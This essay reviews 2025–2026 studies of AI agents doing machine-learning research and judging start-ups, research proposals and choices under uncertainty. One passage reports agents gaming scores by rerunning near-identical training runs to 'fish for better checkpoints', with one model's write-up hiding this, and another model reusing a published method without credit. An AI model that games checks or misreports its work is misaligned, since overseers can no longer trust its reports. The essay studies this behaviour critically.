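Machine learning is the easiest science for an agent to do alone, because its experiments are programs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that benchmarks can measure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain the model, wrote the code and tried it. A separate program scored each attempt, and the agents could see one another's results. Each attempt took about half an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

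The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had worked for an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent's model use cost about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, plus the computing for the trials, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

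The researchers, however, could not see a result and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 methods, and picking the top score favours methods that got lucky. If all 150 were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would still be about 5 points above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

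Thirty runs that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction. A poor starting point doesn't matter much when a trial takes only half an hour.

The agents' methods were mostly conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published approach. When a judge rejected methods that were not novel enough, the novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for human ideas. Novelty rose similarly for power seeking. In a later audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents could evidently produce more novel methods when forced to, but novelty did not reliably improve the results.

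### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions without a score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's new data differ from its training data. An agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and its own GPUs to write a paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

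One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents began to go wrong when those hypotheses ran into difficulty.

The agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Suppose an idea has a 20% chance of being right, and that right ideas pass a weak test 30% of the time while wrong ideas pass it 5% of the time. A failed test should lower the idea's chance of being right only to about 16%. If right ideas passed 90% of the time, a failure would lower it to under 3%, and dropping the idea would make sense.

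One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this reasoning a "'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

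Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes but mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up $3,000 in just over two days. The scores may be somewhat harsh, since there were only two questions and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an agent had written the papers. The agents also had to submit something, whereas a human team in the same position could have admitted that it had nothing worth publishing.

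### A method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI tried a task between these two, with a clear score but a high standard for success. It asked models to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

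Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Epoch reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and excluding improvements that broke the terms of the task. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually do well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention them. Repeating runs this way was also the most common form of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, accounting for 26 of 39 cases among 1,601 methods. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps because their agents had no score that a lucky repeat could raise.

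Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. The study by Kirgis and colleagues describes the same mistake, but Fable 5.1 abandoned an idea that people had already shown to work. No model matched the original, even with the paper to read, so a lack of ideas was only part of the problem.

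SDPO is a demanding standard because it is one of the human ideas that succeeded. Many capable researchers given 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to invent something as good. Epoch's result shows that these models could not reliably match a successful team, but it does not show how they compare with a typical one.

### Why the results differ

Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why the model succeeded in one study and failed in the other. Differences in the tasks and the division of work are more likely explanations.

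| Study | People supplied | Agents did | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues (2025) | Topics, some ideas, all the experiments | The other ideas | Expert reviewers |
| Gottweis and colleagues (leukaemia) | Disease, final choice of drugs, laboratory work | Candidate drugs and reasons | Growth of cells |
| *Robin* | Disease, laboratory work | Candidate drugs, data analysis, revision | Behaviour of cells |
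| Chen and colleagues | Faults and benchmarks | Ideas, code, trials, revision | Fixed scores |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research questions | Ideas, code, trials, revision, papers | Original authors |
| Owen and Bye | Task and baseline | Ideas, code, trials, revision, write-ups | Fixed score, then researchers |

A clear score helps agents most when they revise. Chen and colleagues' agents learned within the hour whether a change had helped, and could then keep or drop it. A reviewer's comment that an experiment is unconvincing gives an agent much less guidance, because the agent has to work out what a convincing experiment would look like.

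But Epoch's task also had a clear score, so this can't be the whole explanation. How long each trial takes also matters. If 2% of an agent's ideas work, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one good idea in 150 independent attempts, but only an 11% chance in six. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one agent's last experiment took nine hours. An agent running one experiment at a time could fit only 16 of that length into six days, compared with 288 that take half an hour. An agent can therefore look far more inventive on a task with short trials even if its ideas are no better.

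Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw the same pattern when agents tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. They made progress by choosing and combining techniques like those already in the literature, and by reading noisy results carefully.

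The studies also used different standards of comparison. Chen and colleagues' agents had to beat ideas that nobody had been allowed to refine, while the agents in the other two studies were measured against a successful invention and the standards of a leading conference. The three studies are therefore consistent with an agent that is good at improving a known approach but poor at recovering when an approach fails.

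In all three, people had already found the gap. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had more freedom because they had to decide what would count as an answer, but the question came from researchers who had spent months on it. This is still the usual arrangement at AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reports that AI proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

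Without a score, failures can also go unnoticed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that on tasks with vague standards, agents may produce convincing research containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study noticed the failures because they knew the subject extremely well. A company considering an unprecedented product has no such reviewer, because nobody has already spent months finding the answer.

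### When the simulator is wrong

The newest models may be better at revising, at least on a well-defined problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent gets a sample of unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it and data from one heating experiment. The agent can design four more experiments, and must then estimate the material's properties, with 95% intervals, and predict a measurement it cannot make. In some cases the simulator leaves out part of the real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample or heat lost through its sides, and nobody tells the agent.

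An agent can get a precise wrong answer here by gathering more of the same data. Suppose the material conducts heat 0.2% better for each degree it warms, but the simulator keeps conductivity constant. If the agent heats one side by 10 degrees, the sample warms by about 5 on average, and the estimate comes out 1% above the value for a cold sample. Repeating that experiment four times would narrow the interval without revealing the error. Heating one side by 100 degrees would give an estimate about 10% above the cold value, and the disagreement between the two estimates would show that something was missing from the simulator.

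When the tool given to the agents left out some of the physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting. To succeed, an agent had to doubt the tool and find an experiment that would expose the fault. The agents faced a limited form of unawareness, because their list included the material's properties but not the reason for their errors.

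Ordinary research is less structured. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, including planning research projects.

A company can apply the heating test's main lesson with today's models by reserving part of its agent's budget for experiments where the agent's theory predicts no effect. Suppose the theory is that people want the product because it saves them a weekly trip. People who already get the same goods delivered should then have little interest in it. If they order as often as everyone else, there is a reason for buying that the theory leaves out, and the company can look for it before building the factory.

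## Can models pick good ventures and research ideas before results are known?

A language model can write a thousand product ideas in an afternoon, but a company may have the money to build only one. Cheap tests can rule out some of the bad ideas. The most important results still take years, so someone has to choose with little evidence.

The harder question in the dispute between Felin and Csaszar is whether models can choose good ideas, because bold ideas are easy to produce. A model told to be creative will explain why a table is conscious. Producing such ideas is useful only if someone can tell which few to back. In his essay for Chatterji and colleagues, Felin denies that a language model can evaluate a new theory. Csaszar replies that a rough evaluator is enough if it can search through enough options, but this is true only if its scores are at least somewhat related to the options'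 true value.

Researchers have tested whether models can pick good ventures and research ideas by comparing models' choices with experts' choices, by asking models to predict outcomes already on record, and by asking them to predict outcomes that nobody yet knows. Predictions of unknown outcomes are the best evidence, because a model can agree with experts who are wrong, and it can "predict" a recorded outcome by recalling it from its training data.

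### Agreement with experts

The early studies measured how closely models agreed with human experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim compared a model's ratings of business plans from a start-up competition at a leading business school with those of venture capitalists and other experienced investors. The correlation was about 0.52, which was impressive for the models of 2024 and suggested that a model could do a first sort of the plans for investors.

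The correlation of 0.52 between the model's ratings and the investors' provides very little evidence about whether the model could pick successful start-ups. Suppose the investors' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with how the start-ups eventually do. If the model has learned only to imitate the investors, its ratings should have a correlation with success of about 0.52 × 0.3, or 0.16. But correlations of 0.52 and 0.3 are mathematically consistent with any value between −0.66 and 0.97, so the model could be much better than the investors or misleading. More data on how closely the model agrees with the investors would not show which.

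Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) also used experts as the standard in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*. They had several models rank business models, 60 in each of two studies, and varied the instructions and the role each model played. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the rankings resembled those of human experts. One answer to one prompt is therefore a poor basis for a company's decision.

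Strategists often judge an unfamiliar plan by comparing it to an older one. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) tested this skill. The model missed few valid analogies but accepted false ones that were similar only on the surface. People found fewer valid analogies, but a larger share of the ones they chose were sound. Csaszar and colleagues read the study more favourably, as evidence that models are better than people at matching structurally correct analogies when several analogies compete.

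Both patterns can be useful, depending on whether the company checks the cases before relying on them. Imagine 100 past launches, of which 10 resemble the company's plan. A model accepts 30 of them, including nine of the ten, while a manager accepts five, including four of the ten. If the company can check each case in an hour, the model's list is better, because 30 hours of work will find nine good precedents. If the company follows the precedents without checking them, the manager's list is better, because 80% of its cases are good precedents, compared with 30% of the model's.

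### Outcomes a model may have read about

Predicting what happened to real companies seems a more direct test, but a model's training text may include the answer. If each case has two possible answers, a model that has memorized the outcomes of 40% of the cases and guesses at random on the rest will get about 70% right without any foresight.

Removing the names helps only a little, because a description can still identify the company. A website where people rent out spare rooms to travellers is recognisably Airbnb. *Time Machine Experiments* found that telling the model to forget what came later doesn't reliably work either. Kanis and colleagues used two Kickstarter campaigns from 2023, so their chatbot's training data may have included the outcomes.

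Simulated markets avoid this leak because their results don't appear in news coverage that a model could have learned from. But the designers of a simulation write the rules that turn decisions into profits, so a good score shows skill at a game with known payoffs.

### Thirty campaigns that were still open

Csaszar and colleagues open with a story about Alan Turing, who told Claude Shannon over lunch in 1943 that he wanted to build only a mediocre brain, like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company. The machine would take in facts about prices and answer the question "Do I buy or sell?" Their Kickstarter benchmark asks models a version of this question before anyone knows the answer.

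The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that launched after the models' training ended. A model turned each campaign page into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the money raised so far. Nineteen language models then compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons each. The researchers collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results came in.

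For comparison, 346 managers each judged a few pairs, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any software. The last column of the results table gives the money raised by each evaluator's five top-ranked projects, as a share of the money raised by the five most successful projects. The bottom three rows are benchmarks, two of them calculated from the published list of funds raised.

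| Evaluator | Rank correlation with results | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Rule: physical products above software | 0.54 | 69% | 42% |
| Rule: two biggest successes first, the rest at random | 0.19 | 57% | 82% |
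| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The best model clearly did better than the managers. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and three investors are a small sample of the profession.

Someone who always preferred a physical product to software, and tossed a coin between two projects of the same sort, would have beaten the best investor on both measures of accuracy. The thirteen physical products raised $1,265,601 in total, while the seventeen apps, websites and other software projects raised $59,686. Such a rule is easy to find once the results are in, and nobody proposed it beforehand. But a model that has read about thousands of earlier campaigns may well have learned that backers rarely pay for an unfinished app.

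The rule alone does not explain the best model's score. To reach 79% by following it, a model would also have to order about 71% of the same-sort pairs correctly, and the rule cannot rank those. So the model probably used other information about what backers like. Still, the exercise suggests that experience with loosely similar cases can reduce much of the uncertainty here, despite Knight's doubts about such cases.

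Nearly all the campaigns had also been running for at least two weeks when the evaluators made their forecasts, so backers had probably pledged a good part of the money already. The evaluators' uncertainty was partly about an existing fact they could not see, which Townsend and colleagues call actor ignorance. A forecast made before launch would also have to allow for things that had not yet happened.

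### Choosing the model

Gemini 2.5 Pro was ranked best of the nineteen models only after the results were known, but a company has to choose its evaluator beforehand. The top score among nineteen models usually reflects some luck as well as skill.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, without human evaluators. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models stayed near the top, but the correlation between the models' standings in the two tests was only about 0.54. Of the three general benchmarks they tried, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, predicted the models' success, and it explained about a third of the variation between them. Anthropic's Claude models, which did well on most benchmarks, came near the bottom. All these models are now a year old or more, and their successors may rank quite differently. It makes sense for a company to test candidate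 models on its own past decisions, using ones that can't have been in the models' training data.

Combining models added almost nothing here, which appears to conflict with the finding of Doshi and colleagues. The likely reason is that each model's ranking already combined 58 comparisons for every project. The best pair of models reached a correlation of 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Larger groups did worse than Gemini alone because they included weaker models.

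Acquisitions would be a harder test than Kickstarter campaigns because their value depends partly on how well the buyer merges two workforces and keeps the customers. A model could judge the target well and still misjudge whether the buyer will ruin it. The Kickstarter benchmark doesn't test that kind of judgment, since backers alone decide the result. *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision-Making* (Qu, Kumar and Tong, 2026) examines predictions about acquisitions, and Csaszar and colleagues cite it as early evidence for using models as a first filter.

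### Right more often, and poorer

The managers' combined ranking ordered pairs of projects barely better than chance, yet the five projects it ranked highest raised far more money than the best investor's top five. Two projects account for this: a ring for controlling a computer, which raised $481,926, and a modular vacuum cleaner, which raised $428,684. Together they raised 69% of the money raised by all thirty projects.

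Any top five that included both projects captured at least 78% of the possible money, while one missing either could capture at most 66%. The best investor captured 50%, so must have picked exactly one. The table shows that an evaluator who recognised these two projects and ordered the other 28 at random would have got almost the same three scores as the managers. The managers' ranking of those 28 may therefore have been close to noise.

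Csaszar and colleagues rightly conclude that accuracy at the top of the list can matter more than accuracy overall, but the evidence that any evaluator is accurate at the top is thin because it consists of two projects. Five projects picked at random would include both only 2% of the time, so the twelve evaluators who captured most of the money were probably not just lucky, though five picked at random from the physical products would include both 13% of the time. One version of Grok captured 89% of the money when it reasoned before answering and 42% when it did not, but this is weak evidence of a large benefit from reasoning because the gap came from missing a single project.

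Returns in venture capital are even more lopsided. Suppose a fund invests $1 million in each of ten start-ups, chosen from 100. Of the 100, eighty will return nothing, nineteen will return $3 million each and one will return $100 million. A model trained on past start-ups picks eight of the nineteen ordinary successes, but never the exceptional one, which resembles nothing in its training data. A human investor picks only three ordinary successes but has a 30% chance of including the exceptional one.

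| | Model | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of picks that pay off | 80% | 33% |
| Profit if the exceptional start-up is missed | $14 million | −$1 million |
| Profit if it is included | never happens | $99 million |
| Average profit | $14 million | $29 million |

The model is right more than twice as often as the investor but earns half as much. The investor earns more on average as long as the chance of including the exceptional start-up is above 15%.

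It would be hard to discover this from results. The model beats the investor in seven funds out of ten, and there is a 17% chance that the investor will run five funds in a row without a large success. A firm that compared the two after three or four funds would quite likely dismiss the wrong one. A company that can build only one factory and could not survive a loss might reasonably prefer the model's picks, even though the investor's average is higher.

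*Data-Driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2025) studies venture capital firms that adopted machine learning and similar tools. The firms then shifted towards start-ups that resembled earlier ones and got better at avoiding failures among these, but they backed fewer of the rare start-ups that became major successes. Felin cites the study as evidence that prediction from past data leads investors away from what is new.

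The investors Bonelli studied made their investments before ChatGPT, since a major success takes years to become apparent. The tools available then mostly looked for patterns in records of earlier start-ups. Today's language models can also read a business plan and reason about why customers might want the product. The Kickstarter results show that models can sometimes identify large successes, at least among gadgets.

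The older tools may also have been trained to predict the wrong thing. If developers train a program to predict whether a start-up will survive, a surviving company worth $100 million counts the same as one worth $3 million. They could weight each case by its value instead, but then a few famous companies would dominate the training, and the program would learn whatever those companies had in common, including much that was accidental. If one start-up in a hundred is exceptional, even 5,000 past cases would include only 50 exceptional ones to learn from, and the next may be unlike all of them. Better targets would only partly solve this problem.

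### What disagreement is worth

Some evidence supports Felin's warning that averaging can hide a promising idea. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2025) found that start-ups in venture competitions were more likely to succeed when judges disagreed about them.

Lopsided payoffs offer one explanation. Suppose five judges score two start-ups from 1 to 5, giving the first a 3 from everybody and the second 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1, so that both average 3. Suppose also that each extra point triples a start-up's value, so that a score of 1 means $1 million, 3 means $9 million and 5 means $81 million. If each judge is equally likely to be right, the first start-up is worth $9 million on average and the disputed one about $35 million. An investor who can hold many start-ups should take the disputed one.

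Felin would add that some judges should reject a valuable theory at first. Both explanations may be true, but neither makes disagreement a reliable way to pick good ideas. Many bad ideas also divide opinion because two judges out of five have misunderstood them.

Models complicate this further because much of their agreement comes from shared training. In the Kickstarter test, the rankings from most GPT-5 versions correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, while the investors agreed only modestly. If five versions of one model all give an idea a 3, a company learns little about whether five people would do the same.

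Csaszar and colleagues count a model's consistency as a strength, since people often give different answers to the same question. But investors sometimes make a random mistake and fund an unusual venture that succeeds, and funds that all followed one model would lose that chance.

### Choosing research ideas

Research proposals are harder to score than Kickstarter campaigns because people disagree about what a project's success is worth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

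Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one at least two points above the other. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time.

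Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and none of the other eighteen models did measurably better than guessing. Even the 60% could be luck, because the best of nineteen models guessing independently on 92 pairs would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is a sign of some real ability, although both figures come from the same pairs. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models from the same year were proving famous conjectures, so a lack of general intelligence doesn't explain the low scores.

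Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Yang, Felin and Zenger (2026) warn that models bring their own biases to strategic judgments, and Chatterji and colleagues cite their work as evidence of AI's present limits. Baig and colleagues measured two such biases. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question shown to them, although the researchers had instructed them not to focus on this. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question.

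A company can easily correct for these faults by presenting the options in both orders and leaving out the original request. It is less clear how to correct for shortcuts. For example, models given examples of researchers' past preferences often just identified which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The experts' judgments were also unreliable. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers who compared the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They had about six minutes for each proposal on the first reading. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also judged the proposals without any discussion.

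The filter raised agreement by discarding disputed cases, which makes sense for building a test with clear answers. But if Gius's result about start-ups also holds for research, the best ideas may be among those the filter removed. Agreement also does not show that the preferred proposals would have worked. In the experiments by Si and colleagues, reviewers greatly overrated the model's ideas before people carried them out. A model that matched the experts perfectly on TASTE would also reproduce any errors in their judgment.

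### Choosing the next experiment

Models do much better once someone has given them a problem and they can see results as they go. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended machine learning tasks. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run. The same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so that programming skill would not be mistaken for good judgment.

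Sherburn measures that judgment by how much computing the experiments use. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, but their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. The models seem to have improved mainly by reaching a good result sooner, rather than by finding a much better one.

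TasteVal and TASTE are therefore compatible. Someone who picks a poor experiment in TasteVal learns from the result and can pick a better one next, whereas a model given a TASTE proposal judges it once, without seeing any results. The skill that TasteVal measures is valuable to a company that can run a series of small tests, but of little use for choosing which of two factories to build.

Social science shows a similar division. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A careful reader can point to a flaw in a study's design, but whether a question was worth asking may become clear only after other people have built on the answer. Models therefore get less practice at picking questions, and tests of that skill depend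 more on the judges' opinions.

### What forecasting contests measure

Models now do very well in forecasting contests, where the questions have clear answers. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported that October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring and about 20 points the spring before. Metaculus usually calculates the gap between two sides as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. A 20-point gap is therefore like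 one side giving 61% to the true outcome when the other gives 50%, while a 0.26-point gap is like 50.1% against 50%.

These results partly answer Knight's objection that nobody can check an estimate about a nearly unique case. A contest scores the same forecaster on hundreds of unrelated questions, which is enough to measure calibration. An estimate can therefore deserve some trust even when it is about a one-time event.

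It is uncertain how far that trust extends to forecasts about a new product. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections, prices and court rulings may have no special insight into what hospitals will pay for a product they have never seen. Judging the new forecast by that record again relies on a loose class of similar cases, this time past forecasts rather than factories.

Contests also leave out much of what makes a decision Knightian. Someone must first write a question with a list of possible answers, a date and a rule for deciding who was right. Contests therefore test judgment under ambiguity but mostly remove unawareness. For example, if nobody writes a question about whether a regulator will class a company's product as a medical device, forecasters aren't penalized for overlooking that possibility.

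One could test this missing skill by having agents and managers separately write down, before a launch, the questions they thought the company should ask. A year later, judges would list the events that had mattered most and count how many each side had asked about, without knowing which side had written which questions. The organisers would have to limit the number of questions so that neither side could win just by asking more.

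Forecasting contests usually ask about events that the forecasters can't influence, while a company wants to know what will happen if it acts. If it asks an agent to forecast sales to hospitals and to gyms, then sells only to hospitals, it can't score the forecast for gyms. Companies that make many small decisions can fill such gaps by occasionally choosing at random. A board wouldn't choose the site or purpose of a factory that way, so for the largest decisions the agent's forecasts for rejected options will never be scored.

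## How agents act when the odds are unknown

A company can't score its agent's forecasts for options it rejected, and it may wait years to score the others. It therefore needs some idea of how the agent behaves when evidence is scarce. Ideally, the agent would notice that it has no good basis for a probability. It could then gather information, diversify, put off irreversible steps or ask somebody. The danger is that it will act as if it knew the odds.

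### A number without grounds

Language models have become good at keeping probabilities consistent. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) tested GPT-5 on rules that people often break, such as the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, and found its answers more coherent than people's. But coherence doesn't show whether a probability has a basis. A model that gives a new product a 73% chance of success and a 27% chance of failure is coherent, and so is one that gives it 20% and 80%.

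The probabilities a model uses to pick its next word are no better guide, because they are probabilities of words rather than of events. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) examined them in simple situations with equally likely outcomes, where the correct probability is easy to calculate. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat put too much probability on the outcomes they named, and telling them that the process was fair or random helped only slightly.

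A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about unfamiliar subjects. Suppose it gives 100 statements a 70% chance of being true, and 70 of them are. Fifty of the statements concern familiar subjects, and 45 of those are true. The other fifty concern unfamiliar subjects, and only 25 of those are true. The 70% estimate is too low for the familiar statements and too high for the unfamiliar ones, which include statements about the new product.

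A company can easily check a model's probability estimate by asking for it many times in different words. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) treats variation in the answers as one sign that a model cannot tell how reliable its own evidence is. If the answers range from 20% to 80%, the company should not trust any one of them. Steady answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same baseless figure every time.

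### The urn with the unknown mix

Ellsberg also described a simpler test than the three-colour urn, in which one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds them in an unknown mix. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave choices like this to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning switched on. When they stated the odds, the model followed expected value closely. When one option had unknown odds, the model nearly always avoided it, although the payoffs gave it no reason to.

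In a single round this caution does no harm. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that it doesn't help either, because a player who picks a colour by tossing a coin has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix of colours.

With a second round, the unknown urn becomes the better choice. Let *p* be the share of red balls. The player puts the first ball back and then bets on the colour it showed, which wins with probability

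*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The chance of winning is never below 50%, and it is 58% if the urn is 70% red. The player doesn't need to know or guess the mix to do at least as well as with the known urn. An agent that always avoids unknown odds would miss this advantage and its equivalent in business, where a small trial in an unfamiliar market also provides information for the next decision.

Tak and colleagues also found that moods unrelated to the decision changed the model's choices. Prompting it to act sad made it avoid the unknown urn even more, while adding a "sadness" signal to its internal calculations made it avoid the urn less. So a small model's caution may not reflect a consistent way of handling unknown odds.

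### Judging well and choosing badly

Larger models may estimate better without choosing better. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 sixteen classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as how much to infer from a small sample. Six tested preferences, including one from Ellsberg's work. The more advanced models usually answered the belief questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while its predecessor got two. But the more advanced models also had preferences more like people's. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

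Bini and colleagues count those human answers as irrational because they violate expected utility theory. Ellsberg would have disagreed that the answers to his own question were irrational. Still, the split suggests that a company should test an agent's choices as well as its estimates.

Newer models show the same gap. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment on eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The models' probability estimates stayed close to the correct Bayesian figures, but cues irrelevant to the payoffs changed which investments they recommended.

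How someone asks for a decision can matter too. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post, reports 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When the models chose between two gambles, they tended to take the safer one. When they priced the gambles separately, they put a higher price on the riskier one. The post gives the example of a sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job and another with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. (It calls their expected values equal, but they are $240 and $280.)

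An agent like this can lose money without taking any risk. Suppose it holds the safe lead, which it prices at $200, and it prices the risky one at $260. It will sell the safe lead for $200 and buy the risky one for $260. It will then trade the risky lead for the safe one if offered a straight swap, which leaves it with the lead it started with and $60 less. All these odds were known, so missing information can't be the cause.

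A company can't find out an agent's attitude to risk by asking, either. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared 29 models' survey answers about risky activities with their choices between lotteries, and found no significant correlation. Claude Opus 5's survey answers favored whitewater rafting, but it chose a certain payment over a gamble. People also take risks in some parts of life and not in others, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, but it does mean that a company should test an agent on decisions like the ones it will face.

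An agent's choices don't reveal what odds it had in mind either. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) develops a way to measure how consistently an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, and tries it on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In simulations, the method could estimate this consistency quite precisely from choices but left the agent's beliefs and values uncertain, because different combinations of the two produce the same choices. Suppose an agent refuses to spend $1 million on a launch that would bring in $4 million if it worked. It may put the chance of success at 20%, or at 40% and weigh losses heavily. To correct the agent, the company would need better evidence about customers in the first case and clearer instructions about how much the company can afford to lose in the second.

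### Declining to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models declined to answer questions that had no answer, using 20 datasets of questions with missing details, false premises or answers that nobody knows. Larger models did little better than small ones. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science, which the training covered. A carefully written instruction helped models decline.

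A model may notice that a problem can't be solved and still not say so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, but the models often failed to say that a problem had no solution. These models are more than a year old, and later ones may more readily decline to answer.

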